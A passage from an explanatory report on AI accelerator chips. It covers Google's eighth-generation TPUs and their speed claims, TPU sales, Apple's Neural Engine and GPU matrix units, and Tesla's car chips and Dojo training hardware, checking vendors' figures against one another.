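8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps
```

In the new layout, which Google calls Boardfly, the longest path between two chips is seven steps. Four linked chips make up a board, eight boards a group, and 36 groups a pod. Every board links directly to every other board in its group, and every group has an optical link to every other group. A seven-step route that fits this layout crosses the first board, moves to another board in the group, and crosses that board to the chip with the optical link to the destination's group. The fourth step crosses that link, and three more steps lead to the destination.

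Fewer steps reduce delays because the chips must wait for the slowest message at every token. Gupta and Mugazambi claim that Boardfly cuts delays by up to 50% on communication-heavy work, but they name no model or test. The 8i also has a circuit next to its network links that adds up partial results from several chips. Without it, each result would travel to the main arithmetic circuits and back. The 8t keeps the torus because chips in a training run mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

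In November 2026 Google announced two variants that blur the division between training and inference chips. According to Kumari, in *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, but Google connects the chips with the Boardfly network and sells them mainly for inference on confidential data. The hardware protects the data and the model's weights while the chip is processing them. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. Google can evidently turn a training chip into an inference product by changing the network, and Vahdat had already noted in the April announcement that both the 8t and the 8i can run various kinds of work.

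### From 42.5 to 121 exaFLOP/s

According to Vahdat's announcement, an 8t pod delivers 121 exaFLOP/s, "nearly 3x the compute performance per pod over the previous generation". An Ironwood pod delivers 42.5 exaFLOP/s, so the ratio is 2.8. However, the specifications list the Ironwood figure for 8-bit numbers and the 8t figure for 4-bit numbers. The text of the announcement doesn't include the number formats. ServeTheHome also reports the 121 as a 4-bit figure.

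Gupta and Mugazambi explain that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the output of the 8t's matrix circuits. Halving the 4-bit speed therefore gives an estimate of the 8-bit speed:

```
Ironwood, 8-bit:  9,216 chips ×  4,614 trillion =  42.5 exaFLOP/s
TPU 8t, 4-bit:    9,600 chips × 12,600 trillion = 121   exaFLOP/s
TPU 8t, 8-bit:    9,600 chips ×  6,300 trillion =  60.5 exaFLOP/s
```

With 8-bit numbers, an 8t pod is about 1.4 times as fast as an Ironwood pod, and about a tenth of that gain comes from its extra chips. The rest of the "nearly 3x" speedup comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

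Calculations that can use 4-bit numbers do run up to 2.8 times as fast on the newer pod, because Ironwood has no faster mode for 4-bit work. ServeTheHome notes that not every calculation in training can use 4 bits. If half the operations used 4 bits and half used 8, the newer pod would be about 1.9 times as fast as Ironwood. Google claims up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar and up to twice the performance per watt. These measures are more useful to a buyer, but Google does not describe the tests behind them.

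Other headline speeds also depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Google's total of over 1,700 exaFLOP/s for 134,000 linked 8t chips is a 4-bit speed. In 2025 the company claimed that an Ironwood pod had 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. DCD pointed out that the Ironwood figure was for 8-bit numbers and El Capitan's 1.7 exaFLOP/s for 64-bit ones. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* describes the 8i pod's 11.6 exaFLOP/s as an 8-bit speed, but 1,152 chips at Google's 4-bit speed give exactly that total. The 8-bit figure is probably about half as large. Gupta and Mugazambi put the number of active chips in a pod at up to 1,024, which would reduce the 4-bit total to 10.3 exaFLOP/s.

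### Comparisons with Nvidia's chips

Ironwood and Nvidia's B200 have similar specifications. Ironwood does 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the B200 does 4,500 trillion. Ironwood reads memory at 7.4 TB/s and the B200 at about 8 TB/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore counts each chip as about 2.3 H100s.

The networks differ more than the chips. The links in Nvidia's 72-GPU cabinet give each GPU 1.8 TB/s, compared with 1.2 TB/s for an Ironwood chip. Data that leaves the cabinet uses a slower network, whereas Google's links extend across 9,216 chips. Nvidia's design should therefore suit a model that fits in one cabinet, while Google's should suit a job that needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Ron Westfall, an analyst at HyperFrame Research, draws a similar contrast in TechTarget's article.

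Measured comparisons are harder to interpret. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, the product page, presents these customer results:

- Citadel Securities, a trading firm, runs some workloads two to four times as fast, at 30% lower cost.
- Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, trains its models twice as fast at no extra cost.
- Lightricks, which makes video software, completes 40% more training steps per day.

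These claims come from Google's marketing and do not name the older hardware, so they can't show how a TPU compares with a current Nvidia chip. Lightricks also rewrote its code for JAX, Google's machine-learning library, when it moved to TPUs, so part of its gain may come from the new software.

Google's published gains for the 8t and 8i are relative to Ironwood, and neither the announcement nor the technical description compares the chips with one from Nvidia. Outsiders have had little chance to test them. Vahdat promised general availability in 2026, but in mid-November the product page still marked all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". At 4 bits, the 8t leads Nvidia's B200 by 1.4 to 1, but this comparison favours Google because Nvidia had already announced a newer generation, Vera Rubin, in January 2026.

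In Google's own tests, the old K80 GPU matched the first TPU on one of six neural networks. This is evidence against the broad claim that Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate made to TechTarget, that chips designed for one application "will always [perform] better than any general-purpose architecture". Benchmarks such as MLPerf provide better evidence, because firms run the same models to the same accuracy under published rules. Unlike peak speeds, the results also reflect the software and the network connecting the chips.

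### Renting and buying TPUs

Google uses TPUs to train and run its Gemini models, and also for Search, Photos and Maps. Outside customers have been able to rent TPUs through Google's cloud since the second generation. Ironwood has been generally available there since November 2025, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). The smallest Ironwood rental is a virtual machine with four chips, and the largest is the full pod. Customers cannot buy a single TPU as a card for a desktop computer, as they can with a consumer GPU.

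Until 2026, all of these customers used chips in Google's own facilities. In July, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google had begun to sell TPUs for use in other firms' buildings. It sells whole systems that combine the chips with optical networking, compilers and other software. Google knows where every TPU in its own data centres is and can cut off a customer's access, but it has no direct control over a system in a buyer's building. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, Vahdat (2026) counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities.

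Other cloud companies will offer TPUs too. Oracle announced on 27 October 2026 that its cloud would have them in 2027, with capacity growing over several years. It did not publish a price or the number of chips. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, also mentioned an agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure provider. *Oracle станет первым гиперскейлером, предлагающим Google TPU* (ServerNews, 2026) describes a venture between Google and the investment firm Blackstone for an American cloud with TPUs, which may open before Oracle offers its TPUs.

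Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish its revenue from TPUs. *Google* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, gives two forecasts. The investment bank TD Cowen expected TPU sales of $9.4 billion in the second half of 2026 and $62.5 billion in 2027. Wells Fargo expected about $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone and $99 billion in 2027.

The third-quarter results cast doubt on the Wells Fargo figure for that quarter. Google Cloud's revenue rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion. Kurian called its cloud platform the strongest contributor to growth and TPU systems "a meaningful contributor". If Google counts TPU system sales separately from the platform, those sales must have added less than half of the increase, or under $7.8 billion.

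Some systems have probably reached their buyers, because Alphabet already records revenue from selling them, and firms normally do this when the customer takes control of the goods. Most deliveries are still to come. In July the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that only a small part of the revenue from existing deals would fall in 2026 and the "vast majority" in 2027. In October she said that Alphabet was using up cash by building systems before it had sold them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow*.

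Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known outside customer. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to supply it with TPUs worth tens of billions of dollars, and media reports in 2026 described talks on a similar deal with OpenAI. Anthropic was already using some TPUs in April 2026, according to an analyst quoted by TechTarget. Reuters did not name the buyers behind the third-quarter sales, so its report does not show whether Anthropic has received any systems for data centres outside Google's.

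## Apple's Neural Engine and GPU accelerators

Apple builds its machine-learning hardware into the main chips of its phones, tablets and computers. Each is a system on a chip, which combines the CPU, the GPU and blocks for narrower jobs such as video compression. One of these blocks is the Neural Engine, a machine-learning accelerator. Since October 2025, Apple has also put a matrix unit in every GPU core of its new M-series chips, which go into Macs and some iPads. Apple sells its chips only as part of its devices.

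### The Neural Engine from the A11 to the M6

The first Neural Engine came in the A11, the chip in Apple's 2017 iPhones, and Macs got one with the M1 in 2020. Operating systems and apps use it mostly for vision, speech and language models. Apple publishes very little about how it works, so most of the technical detail comes from outsiders. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) measured the engine on M1 and M5 chips and reverse-engineered the software that controls it.

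In Bryngelson's tests, an M1-generation Neural Engine reached about 12 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Apple advertised 16 cores for the engines of both the M1 and the M4, but the advertised core count is a poor guide to speed. The compiler, which translates a network into the engine's instructions, divides the work among only 4 cores on the basic M1 but 16 on the M5.

Apple rates the M4's Neural Engine at 38 trillion 8-bit operations per second. *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites a measured peak of about 19 trillion on 16-bit numbers. According to Kumaresan, the engine converts 8-bit numbers to 16 bits before multiplying them, so the shorter format reduces memory traffic but does not speed up the arithmetic. But Bryngelson calculates that the M1's engine can do twice as many 8-bit multiplications as 16-bit ones, so it is unclear whether any program can reach 38 trillion on the M4.

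The M6, which Apple announced in August 2026, has two 16-core Neural Engines. Apple (2026) claims up to twice the peak speed of earlier generations and says its system software can use both engines at once.

### Why the Neural Engine saves power

The Neural Engine saves power much as Google's first TPU did, by doing a narrow range of calculations with short numbers. It multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the products in a longer format. Bryngelson checked this by having the engine add up 16,000 ones, and it gave the exact answer. A 16-bit running total would have stuck at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. The longer format lets the engine use small, efficient multipliers without losing much accuracy on images and speech.

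Kumaresan adds that the chip cuts all power to the engine when the engine is idle. The CPU and GPU remain free for other work while the engine is running.

Bryngelson ran a convolution, the main operation in many image networks, on the Neural Engine and the GPU of an M1-generation chip. The Neural Engine was about 3.8 times as fast and 9 times as energy-efficient as the GPU. The M1's GPU had no matrix units, so the gap may be smaller on newer chips.

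### Core ML

Developers normally reach the Neural Engine through Core ML, Apple's software for running trained models in apps. Core ML splits a model into parts and assigns each one to the CPU, GPU or Neural Engine, based on estimates of speed and the overhead of moving data. A developer can request the Neural Engine, but Core ML may not follow the request and does not report which processor ran each part.

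Bryngelson describes a way to send work to the Neural Engine without Core ML. It needs no special permission for ordinary operations, but Apple does not support it and system updates can break it. In 2026 Apple introduced another developer framework, Core AI. Apple listed it beside Core ML in its August announcement but did not explain how much control it gives over the Neural Engine.

### Language models on the Neural Engine

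The Neural Engine is much less suited to writing text than to processing images. Bryngelson measured a memory bandwidth of 85 GB/s on the M1, so the engine must do about 141 operations per byte to reach its peak. A language model with 16-bit weights does about one operation per byte when it writes a token for one user. By the roofline formula, that limits the engine to about 85 billion operations per second, less than 1% of its peak.

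The Neural Engine also takes at least 0.23 milliseconds to start each piece of work. Bryngelson's route divides the calculation for one token into 40 to 50 pieces, which adds 9 to 12 milliseconds per token, so even a tiny model generating tokens one at a time could produce no more than about 110 per second. In Bryngelson's test with 16 requests at once, the GPU was about 2.7 times as fast as the engine and 4.6 times as energy-efficient.

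The engine did better with an encoder, a model that processes a whole sentence at once and does not generate text. It processed single sentences about 4.4 times as fast as the GPU, which matched its speed only when processing about 23 sentences together. Another test used speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute predicts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. This raised the speed of TinyLlama, a small language model, from 35 tokens per second to 42–56 on factual prose and up to 128 on repetitive text.

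Kumaresan's software, Orion, also bypasses Core ML. On an M4 Max, it ran the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, at 170 tokens per second. The CPU on the same chip reached 283. Both produced the same text in a 64-token test.

Training is harder because the engine has no built-in operations for working backwards through a network. Kumaresan and Bryngelson each built this step from the operations it does have. Orion also had to update the weights at every training step, but the compiler fixes them inside the finished program. Recompiling took 4.2 seconds per step, so Kumaresan instead replaced the weight files on disk and reloaded the program, which took about half a second. This cut the time to train a 110-million-weight model for 1,000 steps from about 85 minutes to 22.

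The resulting model was poor. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, fell from 12.3 to either 8.9 or 9.6 (Kumaresan gives both figures). Assigning equal probability to each of the model's 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 10.4. The slower version of the software reached 6.2 in the same number of steps, and Kumaresan attributes the difference to the order of the training text. During the calculations themselves, the faster version averaged 0.66 trillion FLOP/s, about 3% of the engine's measured peak.

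Bryngelson trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, keeping the weights outside the compiled program so that updating them didn't require recompiling. The network reached 90.8% accuracy on an M1 and 90.7% on an M5. These experiments show that training on the Neural Engine is possible, but neither is a reason to prefer it to a GPU.

### Matrix units in the GPU

The M5 added what Apple calls a Neural Accelerator to each GPU core. Peddie compares these units to Nvidia's tensor cores in *Apple ships first 2 nm chip*. According to All About Circuits, developers can program them directly through Metal, Apple's programming interface for its GPUs. Developers therefore have more control over these units than over the Neural Engine.

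Apple has since extended the design to larger chips. The M5 Ultra joins two M5 Max chips, so it has twice as many GPU cores as the M5 Max. The table combines specifications and claims from Apple (2025) and the company's March and August 2026 announcements.

| Chip | Announced | GPU cores | Apple's claim for peak GPU speed on AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | October 2025 | 10 | over 4 times the M4 |
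| M5 Max | March 2026 | up to 40 | over 4 times the previous generation |
| M5 Ultra | August 2026 | up to 80 | up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra |
| M6 | August 2026 | 12 | nearly 30% above the M5 |

The M6 has 20% more GPU cores than the M5, and each core works out to be only about 8% faster. Apple tested these chips itself and did not name the benchmarks. Its announcements give performance as multiples of older chips' performance, not in operations per second, so an H100-equivalent cannot be calculated from them.

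Memory bandwidth has risen less than arithmetic speed. The M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's peak speed on AI work but only 1.5 times its bandwidth. It should therefore process a long prompt much faster, but if bandwidth is the limit, it can generate an answer for a single user at most about 1.5 times as fast.

### Unified memory

On Apple's chips, the CPU, GPU and Neural Engine share the same memory, called unified memory, so they can work on the same data without copying it. The GPU can use most of this memory. In an ordinary desktop computer, the CPU and the video card have separate memory, and the card usually has less. If a model does not fit on the card, the computer has to fetch some of the weights over a slower connection or run part of the model on the CPU.

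Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, the top consumer card when it came out in 2025, has 32 GB of memory. That is slightly too little for the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, even at 4 bits per weight. A Mac Studio desktop with an M5 Ultra can have up to 512 GB, enough for about a trillion 4-bit weights, although the operating system and key-value cache take up some of that.

The M5 Ultra has a large memory but reads it at only 1.2 TB/s, little more than a third of the H100's speed. The table shows the resulting limits for one user, with 4-bit weights. The last row describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion of its weights for each token.

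| Model | Memory for the weights | Data read per token | Limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, all used | 35 GB | 35 GB | 34 |
| 800 billion weights, all used | 400 GB | 400 GB | 3 |
| 800 billion weights, 40 billion used | 400 GB | 20 GB | 60 |

A Mac Studio is most useful for large mixtures of experts. The M6 has at most 32 GB of memory and 170 GB/s of bandwidth, so it has no memory advantage over the RTX 5090.

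The largest configuration has also been hard to supply. Peddie reports that memory prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and by more than 50% in the second. Apple withdrew its largest memory options earlier in the year and brought them back with the M5 Ultra. It scheduled the 512 GB version for late October, a month after the rest of the range.

### MLX

MLX is Apple's open-source library for building, training and running machine-learning models on its computers. It resembles NumPy, a Python library for calculating with grids of numbers, but keeps its data in unified memory so that the CPU and GPU can both use it. Kumaresan notes that MLX runs on the GPU and bypasses the more specialised Neural Engine, as do llama.cpp and MLC-LLM, two other popular programs for running language models.

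MLX can also split a model across several Macs. A macOS update in December 2025 reduced delays between computers connected by Thunderbolt 5. According to Peddie, Apple says that four Mac Studios process up to three times as much inference work as one. With 512 GB each, they would have about 2 TB of memory together.

Macs have been less successful for training. *Profiling Apple Silicon Performance for ML Training* (2025) reports that they perform poorly on language models compared with Nvidia GPUs. That study predates the M5, whose matrix units should narrow the gap in arithmetic speed.

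### The hardware behind Apple's own models

Apple sells computers for running and fine-tuning models, but it has trained its own large models on Google's chips. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes two models for Apple Intelligence, the AI features in its operating systems. One has about 3 billion weights and runs on the user's device. The other runs on servers, and Apple trained it on 8,192 Google TPU v5p chips.

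Apple divided those TPUs into four slices of 2,048 chips. Each slice trained the same model on different text, and the slices combined their adjustments to the weights. Communication between parts of the model was heavier and stayed within a slice.

In June 2026 Apple introduced a third generation of five models, which it built with Google and again trained on TPUs. Apple described the TPUs only as the latest generation. The models run on different hardware.

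| Model | Use | Hardware it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | general tasks on the device | Apple chips |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | speech, images and harder tasks on the device | Apple's most capable device chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud | general server tasks | Apple chips in servers |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | making and editing images | Apple chips in servers |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | complex reasoning and use of software tools | Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud |

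Memory also limits the models that run on the device. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion weights, too many to keep in the main memory of most phones. The device stores them in flash memory, the slower kind that holds apps and photos, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that a request needs. Flash is too slow to load new weights for every token, so the model selects a set for the whole prompt and updates it only occasionally while generating text.

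The server models use Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests without storing users' data. Until June 2026 it ran only on servers with Apple chips in Apple's own data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the move to Google Cloud as its first use of another company's data centres. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs there are from its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

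Apple did not explain in its announcements why it needed Nvidia's GPUs. Before the launch, the technology news site The Information reported that Google's full Gemini model needed more computing power than Apple's servers could efficiently supply, according to Shrivastava's *Apple may rely on Google Cloud, Nvidia compute*.

### Baltra and Apple's future servers

Apple may also be developing a chip specifically for AI servers, though it has not confirmed the project. Jacobs's *Apple plans to mass-produce its first AI server chips in 2026* describes a chip codenamed Baltra, which Apple is reportedly designing with Broadcom, the firm that also helps Google with its TPUs. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, expected mass production in the second half of 2026 and new data centres for the chips from 2027.

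Later reports describe servers with M-series chips. *Leaked Images Give First Look at Apple's AI Servers* (Charlton, 2026) describes pictures of what a leaker called an "Apple M5 Server", most likely for Private Cloud Compute. TechRepublic's *Apple Reportedly Plans M8 Ultra AI Server for 2029* (2026) describes a planned machine with two or four M8 Ultra chips, possibly connected with Nvidia's networking technology. If this report and those on Baltra are accurate, Apple intends to keep using its computer chips in servers even after it has a dedicated AI chip.

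## Tesla's car computers and the Dojo project

Tesla has run two chip projects. One makes the computers that run the neural networks driving its cars. The other, Dojo, was a supercomputer for training those networks. Tesla put its first car chip into production in 2019 and now fits the second generation, AI4, in new cars. It cancelled Dojo in 2025 and restarted it in 2026 with a different design.

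### The 2019 car chip

Tesla's first computer built around its own chip is called Hardware 3. Tesla engineers Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues presented the design at the Hot Chips conference in August 2019. The computer had to fit into existing cars and use less than 100 watts, and each chip had to use less than 40 watts.

The chip combines 12 CPU cores, a small GPU, circuits for processing camera images and two identical neural-network accelerators. Tesla designed the accelerators itself and bought proven designs for the standard parts, which helped it get from the first architecture to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, in 14 months. Each accelerator is a grid of 96 by 96 multiply-and-add cells running at 2 billion cycles per second. Counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation, as for Google's first TPU, gives each accelerator a peak of about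 37 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

The accelerators mainly run convolutional networks. Each cell in Tesla's grid keeps its own running sum while data and weights arrive, whereas in Google's first TPU the weights stayed in their cells and the sums moved. Tesla's grid works on 96 positions in the image and 96 sets of weights at once, so each number that arrives takes part in 96 multiplications. If the weights cover a window of 3 × 3 points in 64 layers of data, each sum has 576 terms, and the grid finishes 9,216 sums, one per cell, in 576 cycles, or about 0.3 microseconds.

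Bannon and colleagues report that 99.7% of operations in a typical neural network are multiply-adds. If a chip sped up only the multiply-adds by a factor of a thousand, the other 0.3% of operations would take three times as long as the multiply-adds. Tesla therefore added separate circuits for the other common steps, such as rounding results back to 8 bits.

Tesla's engineers aimed to keep the grid about 80% busy while it processed one image at a time, because a car cannot wait to collect a batch of 200 images, as Google's servers could with requests. Each accelerator has 32 MB of on-chip memory to help with this, since the main memory supplies only about 68 GB/s. Without the on-chip memory, the chip would need to do more than 1,000 operations on every byte it fetched to reach its peak speed.

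Each car has two of these chips, with separate power supplies and overlapping camera views, so that one can take over if the other fails. Tesla advertises 144 trillion operations per second for the two combined. If both run the same network as a safeguard, the useful speed is half that.

Counting both chips also inflated Tesla's comparison with Nvidia. According to VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self driving chip is six times more powerful* (2019), Tesla compared its computer's 144 trillion operations per second with 21 trillion for Nvidia's Xavier, a single chip. Nvidia's reply, *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, put Xavier at 30 trillion and Nvidia's Pegasus computer, which adds a GPU, at 160 trillion. By Nvidia's figure, one Tesla chip was about 2.4 times as fast as Xavier. Both firms were quoting peak speeds.

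### AI4, AI5 and AI6

Tesla published detailed specifications for the 2019 chip but has given only relative figures for its successors. Tesla's November 2026 roadmap renames these successors SI4, SI5 and SI6, for "super intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap*. The table uses figures from a fuller account of the roadmap, *特斯拉更新 AI 加速器路线图*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

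| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Speed, trillion operations per second | Basis for the speed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 3 | 8 GB | 68 GB/s | 72 | Tesla's specification | in older cars |
| AI4 | 16 GB | 224 GB/s | 216–576 | estimate from Musk's "3 to 8 times" Hardware 3 | in new cars |
| AI5 | 96 GB | 0.8–1.5 TB/s (estimate) | 8,640–23,040 | estimate from Tesla's 40 times AI4 | pilot production |
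| AI6 | 144 GB | not announced | 17,280–46,080 | estimate from Tesla's 80 times AI4 | in development |

The estimate that AI5 equals 4 to 12 H100s is probably too high. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained the factor of 40 as an eightfold increase in computing power multiplied by a fivefold gain from optimising the silicon. If only the eightfold increase raises peak speed, AI5 does about 1,700 to 4,600 trillion operations per second, equal to 0.9 to 2.3 H100s, assuming 8-bit numbers. 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026) reported that Tesla described AI5 as an order of magnitude faster than AI4 at its annual meeting on 3 December 2026, which also fits the lower range.

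Musk announced the tape-out of AI5 in April 2026, according to *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory issues* (Arora). TSMC and Samsung will both make the chip, each using its own manufacturing process. The Samsung version reached tape-out by July, according to a Samsung engineer's since-deleted post, reported in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). At the annual meeting, Tesla said it expected volume production in the second quarter of 2027.

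AI5 may not go into cars. On 22 November Musk wrote that it would go to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, and that AI4 was "enough to solve superhuman driving", according to Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving* (2026). Owners have reason to be cautious about that assurance, because Tesla had led buyers of Hardware 3 cars to expect unsupervised driving, and in April 2026 Musk said that those computers could not do it.

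Tesla had planned an intermediate car chip, AI4.5. In late November Musk said the company had cut the chip's memory from 32 GB to 24 GB, citing cost and bandwidth. Days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Musk had abandoned the chip. Tesla did not immediately comment on the report. CNA's *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports* adds that Tesla was considering lower-power versions of AI5 and AI6 for cars, because the current designs could shorten driving range. IT之家 puts AI5's power at 250 to 800 watts, depending on use, while the limit for the whole Hardware 3 computer was 100 watts.

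Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 to make advanced chips for Tesla, including AI6, at its factory in Taylor, Texas. IT之家 expects AI6 in 2029 or 2030. At the low end of its estimated speed range, AI6 would match the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which customers were already receiving in 2026.

### Dojo's D1 chip and training tile

Dojo's designers wanted to remove the delays of fetching data from separate memory chips and sending it between processors, so they built the D1, a training chip that keeps its data in fast on-chip memory. Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma describe it in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla’s Exa-Scale Computer* as 354 small computers, or nodes, on one piece of silicon. Each node has its own processor, 1.25 MB of memory, matrix circuits and a connection to its neighbours.

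The matrix circuits in each node of the D1 chip did 256 multiply-adds per cycle. At two billion cycles per second, that gave 1.02 trillion FLOP/s per node and 362 trillion for the whole chip, in 16-bit or Tesla's own 8-bit format. At 32 bits, the chip reached only 22 trillion. On paper, the D1 had a little over a third of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100.

The D1's advantage was bandwidth. Each node can load 400 GB/s from its own memory, which adds up to 142 TB/s across the chip, about 42 times what an H100 reads from its main memory. By the roofline formula, the D1 needs fewer than three operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with nearly 300 for the H100. The H100 also has some faster memory on the chip, so this gap applies only to data that does not fit there. Each edge of a D1 can send 2 TB/s to the next chip, more than four times the H100's 450 GB/s.

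Tesla joined 25 D1 chips in a 5-by-5 square called a training tile. Power enters vertically, which leaves the flat surface free for moving data between the chips. A tile reaches about 9,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and has a 15-kilowatt power supply. It can send data to the neighbouring tile on each side at 4.5 TB/s, half the bandwidth inside the tile.

The designers gave up three things to get this bandwidth.

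Each D1 chip had 440 MB of on-chip memory, and each 25-chip tile had 11 GB. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes up 140 GB in 16-bit form, so its weights alone would need 13 tiles, or 325 chips. Two H100s could hold them. Dojo also had 160 GB of ordinary shared memory per tile, but this memory was at the edge of the system and was much slower.

Ordinary processors have circuits that keep copies of the same data consistent and let programs treat memory as one large space. Talpes and colleagues gave these features low priority because they work poorly across very large systems. Tesla's software had to decide where data went, steer work away from dead nodes and check that every message had arrived. Bandwidth also fell with distance, so programmers had to keep most communication local.

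Ordinary packages could not carry as much data in and out of a chip as Dojo needed, so Tesla used a TSMC method for joining chips across an area the size of a wafer. SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* called this method "ludicrously expensive".

Dojo is also hard to classify as specialised. Its nodes have a full general-purpose instruction set as well as matrix circuits, and the Tesla engineers placed the machine "at the edge between general-purpose and application-optimized hardware". It could run many kinds of program, but only if Tesla wrote the software to spread them over thousands of tiny memories.

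### Dojo from 2021 to 2026

- **August 2021:** Tesla unveiled the D1 and the tile. Ganesh Venkataramanan, who led the hardware team, said the aim was to remove bottlenecks at every level of the system, as AIwire (2021) reported. SemiAnalysis noted that Tesla had one tile running in a laboratory and no full system. Tesla was training its driving models on a supercomputer with Nvidia's A100 GPUs, which NVIDIA had publicised.
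- **2023:** Tesla began to deploy Dojo alongside its GPUs. Byrne, in *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training*, reported a plan for 13 exaFLOP/s that year and 100 by the end of 2024, at a cost of more than $1 billion. This was a target. If Dojo had supplied all 100, it would have needed about 276,000 D1 chips.
- **August 2025:** Musk cancelled the project, and news reports described the end of the Dojo team.
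- **January 2026:** Tesla restarted the work under the name Dojo3.
- **April 2026:** Tesla completed the design of AI5. Musk said that the chip would serve the company's training clusters as well as its robots.
- **November 2026:** Tesla's roadmap listed the new training chip, D3, as in development. It will use stacks of separate high-speed memory, as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs do, in place of the D1's reliance on on-chip memory.

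Byrne equated the 100 exaFLOP/s with more than 25,000 H100s. That is correct only if each H100 performs 3,958 trillion operations per second, the figure that assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, 100 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits equals about 50,000 H100s. Both figures are for planned capacity, and the peak speeds in Tesla's slides do not show how quickly Dojo trained a model.

Tesla has not announced D3's speed, memory size or release date. The roadmap describes it as optimised for use in space, among other things, but it isn't clear who would use it there. IT之家 notes that in August 2026 Musk said SpaceX and xAI, his other companies, would use only Nvidia hardware in their data centres on the ground and in space.

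Tesla must train its models mainly on chips it buys, because the D1 is discontinued, D3 is unfinished and AI5 is only in pilot production. The chips it buys are very probably Nvidia GPUs, which it used before and during Dojo.

### The Terafab plan

Tesla and SpaceX also want to manufacture chips. Their joint venture, Terafab, plans a factory in Grimes County, Texas, to make both processors and memory, and Intel joined the project in April 2026. In the long term, Musk aims to produce enough chips each year to draw a total of one terawatt of power.

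*1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports a target of about a million wafers a month by 2032. Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories make chips. About 700,000 of them would be for memory, roughly as many as Samsung, the largest producer, makes now. The article gives the initial investment as $16.8 billion. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) cites a SpaceX filing from May that gives a figure of $55 billion, which could rise to $119 billion.

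In October 2026 Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production at Terafab, with "big error bars", according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. At the December meeting the target was the end of 2028. So far Musk has reported only the start of early construction, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026). Advanced factories in the United States can take three years or more to build, which would put the opening in late 2029 or later. Musk avoided an analyst's question about whether SpaceX had ordered the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Tesla's plans do not seem to depend on the factory yet, since IT之家 found no sign in the roadmap that Terafab would make AI6.

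### Training chips and inference chips

Tesla designed its first car chip in 14 months and put it into mass production. Dojo was still a single laboratory tile when Tesla announced it, and Musk cancelled it four years later. Part of the reason is that the car chip only had to run a few known networks, one image at a time, on a single piece of silicon, whereas a training machine is useful only when thousands of chips work together. For Dojo, Tesla therefore also had to develop the packaging, cooling, network and software.

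Tesla's car computer had a strict power limit and a small budget, and Tesla could spread the design cost over every car it sold. For training, Tesla could buy more GPUs instead of building its own chips, so Dojo had to beat each new generation from Nvidia to be worth continuing.

Dojo does not show that custom training chips are a bad idea in general. Google and Apple both train their models on TPUs, which have large separate memories, so a growing model needs fewer chips than it would on Dojo. Tesla's choice of separate memory for D3 suggests that the D1's small memory capacity was a serious weakness, though Tesla might have struggled with a more conventional chip too.

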